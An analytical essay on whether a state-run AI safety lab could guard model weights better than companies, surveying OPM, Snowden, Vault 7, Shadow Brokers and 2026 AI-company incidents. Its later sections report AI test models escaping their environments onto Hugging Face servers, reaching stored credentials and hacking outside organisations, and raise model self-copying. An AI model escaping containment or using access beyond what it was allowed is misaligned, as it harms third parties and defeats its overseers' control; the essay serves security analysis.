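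Part of the argument was over the claim that a company called CyTech had discovered the breach while demonstrating its product at OPM on 21 April. *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2016) shows that OPM had found it five or six days earlier. The Republicans' own timeline supports this, dating the discovery to 15 April.

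The parties differed mainly over blame. The sequence of thefts is the same whichever party was right about Seymour, and the most damaging facts about OPM's audits come from the inspector general's office rather than from either party. The disagreement about contractors is also easy to resolve, because the attackers stole a contractor's credentials and those were enough to log in to OPM's network.

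### What the files are worth against a lab

Clearance files record private details such as an applicant's treatment for mental illness, drug use, drinking and debts. A foreign intelligence service can use them to identify people with access to secrets and decide whether to pressure or tempt them. In the ODNI case study, Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the NSA, called the files "crown jewel material", and Michael Hayden said they would stay useful to China until the people in them "age off".

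The stolen files could also expose people who were not in them. The CIA investigated its own recruits, so its officers had no OPM files. Someone at an embassy who claimed to work for the State Department but was missing from the stolen records might be a spy. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing for this reason, according to a Washington Post report cited by the security blog Krebs on Security (2016).

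A safety lab that recruited from the nuclear weapons laboratories or the intelligence agencies would employ many people whose files were probably stolen in the breach. Someone who applied for a clearance at 25 in 2014 is about 37 now and could be running a research team. A machine-learning researcher who first applied after the breach would not be in the stolen files. The lab's exposure therefore depends on whom it hires, and companies that hire former officials take on some of the same risk.

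Vetting new staff creates a file of sensitive personal information on every applicant, and someone has to store it. That remained true after the breach, when the government moved background investigations to a new bureau whose computer systems the Defense Department ran. A company that does not vet its researchers has no such files to steal, but it also knows less about which of them a foreign service might approach.

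Krebs reported that a source in the intelligence community had asked whether the attackers could have altered records as well as copied them, and so obtained clearances for people they had already recruited. Krebs gave no evidence that this happened, but OPM's missing logs make it hard to rule out. A lab that relied on clearances to keep out spies would be trusting that nobody had altered those records.

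### Later intrusions

OPM and other agencies have improved their security since 2015, but foreign hackers have kept getting in. In December 2024 the Treasury told Congress of a "major cybersecurity incident" in which intruders had entered through BeyondTrust, a software supplier. American officials blamed China, whose foreign ministry called the accusation groundless (Fortune, 2025).

The FBI suffered a similar intrusion in early 2026. It said the attackers had reached an unclassified network "through a third party", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026). Press reports of a Chinese connection remain unconfirmed. The FBI used the affected networks to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). Although the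 FBI hunts foreign spies inside the United States, it kept data of obvious value to them on a network that attackers could enter through an outside firm's access. A lab that left its weights unclassified because they contained no state secrets might make the same mistake.

The Justice Department (2026) announced in August that it had seized internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms. One, QScan, scanned the internet for connected household and office devices and infected them. The other, QTRouter, routed attacks through those devices so that the attacks seemed to come from elsewhere, sometimes from the victim's own area. A private company in Nanjing ran the operation and sold hacking services to China's military and its main civilian intelligence agency.

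The targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Department of Energy, according to Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026). The Department of Energy matters most here because it oversees the national laboratories, the most likely hosts for an American safety lab. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, reported that the tools had let attackers into highly sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years. In its summary of the case, however, the Justice Department said only that hackers had used the tools to "target" such networks, so an agency's presence on the list does not show that anything was stolen from it.

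### Which failures would a safety lab repeat?

OPM lacked even SL1's multifactor login and basic logs on important systems. Its losses are therefore weak evidence of how a lab at SL3 or SL4 would fare, but better evidence of whether a government agency would reach and maintain those levels.

| Failure at OPM | Would a lab run as an ordinary agency repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audit findings without consequences | Probably | Its managers would also have work they did not want to interrupt |
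| Entry through a contractor | Probably | It would depend on outside firms for chips, software and maintenance, and perhaps for the weights |
| Records in another department's data centre | Depends on the site | A lab inside an existing institution might share its host's network |
| No full list of servers and databases | Possibly, for copies of the weights | Researchers would make many altered versions of a model |
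| Password-only access and missing logs | Probably not | Both are now standard, and cheap compared with the chips |
| Outdated systems | Not at first | It would start with new equipment |
| Very small security budget | Probably not | The cost of a frontier model would make OPM's level of spending hard to defend |

OPM spent little on cybersecurity, even by government standards. In the 2015 fiscal year it spent $7 million, while the Small Business Administration spent $10 million, the Department of Energy $303 million and the Department of Defense $9.1 billion, according to an appendix to the Republican staff's report. A single OC4 operation can cost more than $7 million.

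OPM's inspector general, McFarland, told Congress that some of the agency's most sensitive systems could already support encryption and other protections. OPM could have secured those systems better without replacing them, so old equipment only partly explains its weak security.

Ignored audits are a more serious warning, because the problems they found continued after the breach. Esser thought a core reason authorisations were overdue was that the offices that owned the systems faced no penalty. In April 2015, the month OPM discovered Hacker X2, Seymour extended authorisations that had expired or soon would. The next annual audit, OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015*, found that up to 23 major systems had no valid authorisation and that OPM still had no full inventory of its servers and databases. Two years after the breach,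 auditors were still reporting "significant problems" with the authorisation process, according to FedScoop's *Audit*.

OPM did fix other problems. By mid-2016 it had told the committee that all users needed two-factor login and that new software blocked sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers, from leaving the network without permission. The agency evidently found it easier to buy and install a tool than to make managers stop using a system that had failed its checks.

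A lab would find it even harder to shut down an unauthorised system, because doing so could mean halting a training run on thousands of chips, and the official who decides might also be responsible for the research. Anyone judging a proposed lab should ask whether someone outside the research programme can switch off the lab's systems, and whether officials with that power elsewhere in the same department have ever used it.

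The risk from suppliers is just as likely to recur, but it differs less between governments and companies. KeyPoint was a private firm, as is BeyondTrust, and frontier developers also buy software and hire contractors. A flaw in a product that both use raises the company's risk of theft, *c*, and the government's, *g*. If the lab gets its weights from a company, that company becomes another supplier whose staff and systems the lab has to trust.

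None of these cases justifies setting *g* below *c* merely because the state owns the servers. If a lab is run as an ordinary agency, only its own defences could justify the lower figure.

### Why counting breaches does not settle it

The two parties on the House committee drew almost opposite lessons about who protects data better. Jason Chaffetz, the Republican chairman, praised "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users after they have logged in. He said the private sector had worked this out long ago and the federal government was "a decade or two behind". Cummings stressed the weak security requirements for private companies that handled government data. Neither gave figures for how often data was stolen from each sector.

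A tally of public breaches would not supply one, and would depend on how hard each victim looked for intruders. An organisation that installs better monitoring will find more of them and, at least for a while, appear less secure than one that does not look.

Reporting rules also differ between agencies and companies. Federal law requires agencies to notify Congress of a major incident, and OPM did so exactly a week after it classified each of its 2015 thefts as one. Suppose an agency suffers ten thefts, detects eight and reports all eight, while a company suffers twenty, detects eight and reports four. The public record would then show twice as many thefts at the agency, although it had suffered half as many.

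Agencies do not always report promptly or fully either. In July 2014 OPM acknowledged that intruders had taken material but said it included no personal information, and did not reveal that the documents described its background-investigation systems. In 2026 hackers broke into a DHS network for sharing sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Congress's audit office was expected to find that DHS had been late in telling Congress about this and other incidents, according to the same reporter's *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*.

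A count also treats very different events as equal. In November 2026 someone hacked an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One unnamed source in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. A count would record this as one breach, the same as the breach at OPM. It would also count a single attack on a shared supplier several times if several customers reported it.

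Comparing how long intruders went undetected would be more useful, because the longer they have, the more they can copy. A fair comparison would need figures from agencies and companies with similarly valuable data.

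## What losses from secret programmes show

A government could avoid many of OPM's failures by keeping a safety lab's weights on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. The lab's closest precedents would then be secret programmes rather than civilian agencies, and secret programmes have also lost a great deal. The four best-known American cases are Soviet spying on the wartime atomic bomb project, Edward Snowden's removal of documents from the NSA, and two thefts of hacking tools, one from the CIA and one from the NSA.

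### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, put its weapon designers in an isolated town at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Security officers listened to phone calls and read the mail. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that the officers still "caught not one spy at Los Alamos".

At least four people at Los Alamos were passing information to the Soviet Union. One was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and had held a British clearance for atomic work since 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by British government historians. He worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core. The laboratory's history page *Spies* reports that he gave sketches of the bomb to a courier, Harry Gold. Gold was essential because the authorities were watching weapons scientists and Soviet officials,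 but not him.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, walked into the Communist Party's New York office in October 1944. The Nuclear Museum says he then gave a writer for a Soviet newspaper a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of the implosion bomb.

The Manhattan Project's leaders did not know how much information they were losing. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an official history written in 1944, which credited prompt action with preventing the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". Klaus Fuchs passed secrets for seven years, until 1949, according to Time. He came under suspicion only when American codebreakers deciphered a Soviet message from 1944. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they did so weeks after the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949. Fuchs confessed the following January and received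 a 14-year sentence, and Britain introduced more intrusive vetting for people in atomic work.

Hall had used a different courier, so Gold's confession did not implicate him, and prosecutors never charged him. The public did not learn of the fourth spy, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to Gibson's *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (2025).

The Fuchs case is a better guide to the theft of research methods than of weights. Fuchs could carry what mattered in his head or on a few sheets of paper, as an AI researcher could carry a training technique, and no limit on outgoing data would have stopped him. Stolen weights would also be more useful than his sketches were, because they are the finished product. Wellerstein points out that most of the work of making a bomb lies in producing the uranium or plutonium, which the Soviet Union largely had to work out for itself.

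Hall's motive should also worry a safety lab. In 1997 he said he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous. A lab that hires people because they worry about AI will probably employ some who think it is dangerous for one government to control it.

### Snowden's eleven months

Snowden worked for the contractor Dell as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates the start of his mass downloads to 12 July 2012. Newspapers began publishing the documents about eleven months later, in June 2013.

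None of Snowden's methods needed advanced skills. He began by giving lists of internal web pages to two ordinary download tools that the NSA provided to administrators. He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials. When another administrator asked why his drive was so full, he gave an explanation that fitted his duties. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying set off no alerts for unusual traffic. He then took the files out on removable media.

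The committee puts the total at more than 1.5 million documents, although press accounts have given figures in the hundreds of thousands. Its review is openly hostile to Snowden, and its staff interviewed neither him nor his co-workers. The account of how he copied the files is based mainly on the NSA's forensic work, so the dispute over whether he was a whistleblower hardly affects it.

Vetting had produced a warning about Edward Snowden. In 2010 the CIA, his former employer, refused him access to its information because of an entry in the database that agencies share to check clearances. A later background reinvestigation found nothing against him, but the investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors. By early 2012 he was administering NSA systems.

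The committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. It suggested detecting download tools automatically, disabling drives and ports on the workstations of staff who did not need them, and requiring a second person for every transfer to removable media.

### The NSA's reforms

From June 2013 the NSA drew up 40 security measures under the name Secure the Net. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) includes an account of the new approach from Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks. Two authorised people had to approve decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks. The agency monitored staff for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors checked for breaches of security rules.

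The Department of Defense Inspector General checked seven of the 40 measures in 2016 and found that the NSA had fully or partly carried out four. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) lists a new tiered system of administrators and two-person access to data centres among these four. But auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Requiring two people to enter a room together protects the equipment less well if either can open a rack while the other looks away, and designs for guarding model weights rely on the same kind of rule.

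The NSA had also promised to reduce the number of people with privileged access, meaning powers beyond those of an ordinary user. It could not show how many it had started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them. It removed these users' privileges, told them to reapply, and counted the result as a reduction. The number then rose steadily. The same thing happened with staff authorised to move data onto removable media. The original list of those staff had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

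In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures, but the auditors found that some of those were only partly done. NSA officials replied that they had moved fast in an emergency and called their progress "a good news story". The auditors had picked measures where failure carried a higher risk, so their sample may make the whole programme look worse than it was. Even so, they found server racks unlocked while the agency, which had strong reason to fix the problem, was reporting it fixed.

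Staff also continued to take files home. The Hacker News reports that Nghia Hoang Pho, who wrote hacking tools for the NSA, took files home from 2010 until March 2015, almost two years into the reforms. Russian hackers allegedly then stole them from his home computer. In 2017 prosecutors charged Reality Winner, an NSA linguist, with leaking a single report. The difference between one report and 1.5 million is consistent with the new controls having limited bulk copying, but Winner may have wanted only one.

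### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The agency's own *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) explains what went wrong. A redacted part became public in 2020 after prosecutors used it in court, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, a statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

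The task force concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. The low estimate is about a ninth of the size of Kimi K3, and the high estimate is about 21 times its size. The range is so wide because the network where the tools were kept did not record what its users did. Users also shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed open to users indefinitely.

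OPM had run systems without valid security authorisations. The CIA's network had passed its certification and met every agency requirement of the time, but those requirements were too weak for what the network held. Teams at the CIA had long run their own "mission" systems outside the control of the main computing department, saying they needed speed and special functions. AI researchers would have the same reasons to want their training cluster exempt from the rules that govern the rest of a lab.

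The theft also came nearly three years after Snowden's disclosures. The task force admitted that the CIA had been too slow to add safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches elsewhere in government. A new lab therefore cannot assume it will learn from older agencies' experience just because it belongs to the same state.

The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, from WikiLeaks. The task force wrote that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

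The finished versions of the tools were in a better-protected folder called Gold, which held several terabytes. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer ones were in the folder. The task force also thought the folder's size had made it harder to take. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to testing RAND's view that large files favour the defender, since Gold was about as large as a frontier model. But it is weak support, because the better protection alone may explain the result, and if the thief really took 34 terabytes, volume was not much of an obstacle.

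To prevent a repeat, the task force recommended separating hacking tools, the people who worked on them and the knowledge of how the tools worked, and giving access only to those who needed it. It also complained that no single officer had the power to make sure all the agency's systems were secure.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers began posting the NSA's hacking tools online. The group had a large share of the collection, including three complete tool kits, according to *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Star-Advertiser in November 2017. None of the files dated from after 2013, so Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, places the theft in that year. That would mean three years passed before the first post. The gap could be shorter, because the newest file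 gives only the earliest possible date for the theft.

Fifteen months after the first post, investigators still did not know whether a hacker, an insider or both had taken the files. The intact tool kits suggested that someone had walked out with a thumb drive. Other files seemed to come from different places and times, which fit that explanation less well. A contractor, Harold Martin, had taken home much of the same material over many years, but officials did not believe he had given it to the group on purpose.

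The NSA questioned employees, gave them polygraph tests and suspended some. It also began replacing its tools, and software companies patched the flaws the tools had exploited. The patches reduced the value of the stolen tools, but many computers were still unpatched in May 2017, when WannaCry, malicious software built with one of the tools, infected hundreds of thousands of them. No comparable remedy would work for stolen weights, which run just as well after the owner has fixed every flaw in its network.

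### How the owners found out

| Case | Route out | Amount taken | Time before discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Scientists and technicians, often through couriers | Bomb designs, as sketches and reports | Seven years for Fuchs | Stricter vetting in Britain |
| Snowden | Contract administrator with removable media | About 1.5 million documents | Eleven months | 40 security measures, some only partly carried out |
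| Vault 7 | CIA employee on an unmonitored network | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | About a year | Advice to separate tools, staff and knowledge |
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Much of the NSA's set of hacking tools | Up to three years | Polygraphs, suspensions, new tools |

In three of these cases, insiders (people with authorised access who steal, leak or help an outsider) took the material, and in the fourth, investigators suspected an insider. RAND places a lone insider at OC3, two grades below the attackers people worry about most for a national AI project. The NSA and the CIA devote enormous resources to secrecy but did not reliably stop an OC3 attacker on the networks involved. A lab on a classified network should not be graded SL4 or SL5 for its walls and guards if one administrator can copy everything.

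The owners' internal controls also failed to reveal the losses. Three became known because someone published the material, and Fuchs's came to light because codebreakers read Soviet messages. A foreign service that stole weights would have good reason to use them secretly, so a lab could not expect to learn of the theft from the news and would have to detect the copying itself.

Weights are easier to protect than documents in one respect, because a thief has to get nearly the whole file out for it to be of much use. This gives defenders more chances to notice. Snowden, by contrast, could have done damage with a hundredth of the documents he took.

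### What an air gap still stops

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. An air gap would have blocked the intruders at OPM, who worked remotely. To steal from an air-gapped lab, the same intelligence service would need someone or something inside the building and a second route to bring the data out.

Spies can sabotage a network even when it is isolated from the internet. Implants in the isolated network of Iran's Natanz nuclear plant caused its centrifuges to destroy themselves, in what the Star-Advertiser describes as the NSA hacking unit's most public success. Somebody had to carry the malicious software into the plant, but the operation didn't require bringing anything out. Someone stealing model weights would also have to remove terabytes of data, past whatever searches and port locks the lab used.

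The air gap did little against Snowden, because he already worked inside and carried the files across it. An air gap therefore shifts the risk from remote hacking to staff, suppliers and portable drives. That still helps a lab considerably, because a foreign service can make thousands of remote attempts with little expense or risk of arrest, but has far fewer chances to recruit an administrator.

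### The Mythos test

In 2026 American intelligence agencies used Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, to look for weaknesses in classified systems. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its skill at hacking. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, carried by the Winnipeg Free Press.

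An unnamed official told the Associated Press, in a milder account, that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026). An attacker may be unable to reach a vulnerability, or may need a second one to use it. The NSA declined to comment, so the only public accounts are a senator's second-hand summary and the unnamed official's correction.

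Both versions describe a test that the agencies ran on themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that nobody has claimed that an outsider got in. If the agencies gave the model access to the networks, as such tests normally do, it started inside any air gap. The result is a warning about what an intruder or a disloyal employee could do once inside, but it does not show how likely an outsider is to get in.

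Using AI to search for flaws helps whoever does it first. Defenders have some advantages because they can give the model their source code and network plans, run it openly and fix what it finds. An attacker usually has less information and must avoid detection, but needs only one way in. Isolated networks are harder to fix because staff must carry in each software update by hand. If a lab found a hundred flaws in a day but took three months to install the fixes, a spy could steal the list of unfixed flaws in the meantime.

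Isolation also hampers an attacker who relies on AI. On a connected network, a model running abroad can analyse each response and choose the next step. Behind an air gap, the intruder's malware has to run without that guidance, and a frontier model is too large to deliver with it. An insider could still describe the network to a model outside the lab, or use the lab's own models if nobody monitored the requests.

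Defenders cannot assume that only they have AI tools for finding and exploiting flaws. More than 100 security experts wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good". They were protesting against a June order that barred foreign nationals from using the newest models, which led Anthropic to switch those models off for all customers. The New York Times reported that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute. Earlier that month, Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, had covered a report that the agency was also using the model for attacks. A state lab with its own frontier model could keep testing its defences during such a dispute, a security benefit that a lab borrowing a company's model would lack.

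### Kept secrets and unnoticed thefts

All four cases are failures, so judging secret programmes by them alone would wrongly suggest that secrecy never works. Programmes that kept their secrets leave much less evidence, because some remain classified and there was no theft for a congressional inquiry to document.

Britain's reading of German Enigma messages in the Second World War is the best-known success. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, yet Germany never found out, and the public learned of it only in 1974. The Manhattan Project also seems to have kept its secrets from its wartime enemies. Howard Morland, commenting on Wellerstein's article, wrote that he knew of nothing the Germans or Japanese had learned about the bomb from spies. But both secrets reached the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed it decrypted messages. The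 Soviet Union was Britain's and America's ally at the time, and its agents often acted out of political conviction. A lab's security against one foreign service may therefore be poor evidence of its security against another.

Counterintelligence successes can stay hidden too. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes how the FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist, as a Soviet spy years before the famous cases became public. Officials did not want to arrest him, because charges would have exposed the project. So the security officers were somewhat better at finding spies than their record at Los Alamos suggests.

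Unnoticed thefts distort the record in the opposite direction. If *N* programmes have existed, *k* have suffered a known theft and *u* others have suffered an unnoticed one, the true share of programmes with a theft is (*k* + *u*)/*N*. Outsiders know only *k*. To use invented numbers, four known losses among 50 programmes would make the share 8% if there were no others, and 40% if 16 more programmes had unnoticed thefts. If there were 400 programmes and no unnoticed thefts, the share would be 1%. The record does not rule out any of these possibilities.

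Historical records leave out thefts that nobody discovered, but a lab could estimate roughly how often it would miss one. It could hire a team to try to steal a dummy file as large as its weights, without telling the guards or administrators, and repeat the exercise enough times to estimate what share of attempts the staff catch. If they caught half, each real theft they discovered would suggest roughly one more that they had missed. Real spies may be more skilled or patient than the testers, so the true number of missed thefts could be higher.

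## How well companies protect their weights

Frontier developers have a much shorter record of keeping secrets than the NSA or the CIA. At the end of 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of weights from an AI company. Since then, one company has confirmed that intruders accessed some weights, though the weights were unfinished and the company was not a frontier developer.

### Thefts and leaks

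Fireworks AI runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company said it had found no sign that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets (林, *警惕AI資安風險*, 2026). On 9 November it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The Chinese journalist 杨 describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights (*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026).

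Fireworks blamed a criminal group that wanted money. Such groups steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victim to pay for the computing, so the intruders may not have come for the weights. Nobody has publicly identified the models or shown that the intruders took complete copies. Fireworks took almost five weeks to find out that its first notice was wrong, so a company that reports no loss of weights a few days after a break-in may not yet know whether it lost any.

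The leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND mentions happened after the companies had chosen to share the weights, so nobody had to break through their defences. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted the weights of an older model. A company that lent its weights to a safety lab would likewise have to trust the lab not to leak them.

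In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models, so the intrusion exposed research ideas but not weights. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later. Executives had told employees but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker was a private individual.

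### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented insider theft at a leading developer. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and did not include weights.

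Prosecutors alleged in their 2024 indictment that Ding got the material past Google's checks by pasting it into a notes application on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDF files. Google found the uploads only at the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Its monitoring had missed about a year of copying, but it was then able to reconstruct the theft by searching its logs of his network activity, which OPM and the CIA could not do after their own losses.

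In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, as the Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

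On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each count of trade secret theft carried a maximum of ten years. The State Department later sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

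After the August ruling, Ding's case is a poor example of Chinese espionage, though people who warn about such espionage often cite it. It does show how little skill an insider needed. If a disorganised thief could copy files from Google for a year, a trained one with a foreign service's help could probably have done more. Ding's short sentence also makes the law less likely to deter potential recruits.

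### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of access to their systems or models in 2026, though neither is known to have lost weights.

Anthropic had given only about 40 companies access to Mythos, the model that American agencies later used to test classified networks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private Discord group got in by guessing where the model was located online. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Fortune, 2026). The intruders could query the model but did not have a copy, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But they had used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and the weak point was an outside firm, as it was at OPM.

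A month earlier, Anthropic had published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error (OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026)). The code gave competitors a look at Anthropic's product plans and engineering but not at the model itself.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).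 Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked three other organisations, Fortune (2026) reported.

None of this involved a spy, but a spy who reached the same secrets could have used them to go further. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that a company could also lose its weights if a model copied itself to an outside server, and Thiergart argues that companies should treat their models as a new type of insider.

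A government safety lab would run the same kinds of tests, and probably more of them, because its purpose would be to study dangerous behaviour. It would have to keep the machines where a model can run commands well away from the servers that store the weights. Unlike OpenAI's test environments, a closed network would keep an escaped model off the public internet.

### What companies promise, and what they have reached

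The leading developers promise stronger security for more dangerous models. Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels. The first version of its policy, published in September 2023, required enough security at level 3 that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights", as quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*. Anthropic later reworded the level 3 standard and first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

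Anthropic said the standard involved more than 100 security controls. These included requiring two people to approve sensitive access and limiting how fast data could leave the servers that held the weights, a defence RAND's experts had disagreed about. But the standard did not cover states that targeted the company specifically. Shortly before applying it, Anthropic also narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop a lone insider, so a company could meet Anthropic's level 3 without reaching SL3.

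In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that a company could not meet some of the most demanding requirements alone.

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale directly. The 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's framework, also from 2025, requires extra security for models that OpenAI rates "High" in capability, but it describes the controls without using RAND's levels. None of the three documents commits a company to stopping an OC5 operation.

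Companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept these promises, so even rough outside estimates are useful. In May 2025 Thiergart gave a personal estimate, based on her dealings with the companies, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and "getting solidly to SL3", with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some still well below the rest. She expected companies to move weights entirely into data centres, but said they were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, which a thief could steal without breaking into a data centre.

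The companies have had a year and a half to improve since then. But if her estimate is even roughly right, in 2025 they were about one security level below what they needed against the OC4 operations that leading cyber powers routinely run. A state lab would have to reach and maintain SL4 to be clearly more secure, since matching the companies at SL3 would only give spies another equally difficult target.

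### Gladstone AI's investigation

The harshest public assessment comes from Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by its founders Harris and Harris (2025), concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did.

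If the insiders were right, the companies were almost certain to lose their weights, and a state lab could hardly have done worse. Their claims are very hard to check. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 100 people, including lab staff, former intelligence officers and builders of data centres. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the published text leaves out which models thieves took, when, and from whom. Harris and Harris also blacked out many passages and randomised the length of the gaps, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

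The joke shows only that a researcher suspected spying, not that they knew of a theft. But insiders may well know of thefts that their employers never announced. These claims justify a higher estimate of the companies' risk, but they should not be counted as confirmed thefts. According to the same source, most labs had improved their security somewhat since the earlier investigation.

Their findings on data centres rest on more direct observation. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, who identified an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." The paper does not disclose the method but says that simple additions to the building would block its cheapest versions. The attack would destroy equipment without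 giving anyone a copy of the weights, so it matters more for preventing sabotage than for preventing theft.

A chip called a baseboard management controller is more useful to a thief. It sits on a server's main board, monitors temperature and power, and keeps working when the server is switched off. It can also read the low-level software that connects the hardware to the operating system, so whoever controls it has privileged access to the machine. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these chips. Harris and Harris expect that Chinese intelligence services are already targeting ASPEED, and they want an American alternative. A government lab would probably buy the same servers as the AI companies, in which case a tampered controller would threaten both.

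They also found that data centres had no common security standard. Operators mostly provide the security their customers' contracts require. A government could therefore improve protection without taking possession of any weights, by putting stricter terms in its own contracts or requiring companies to put them in theirs.

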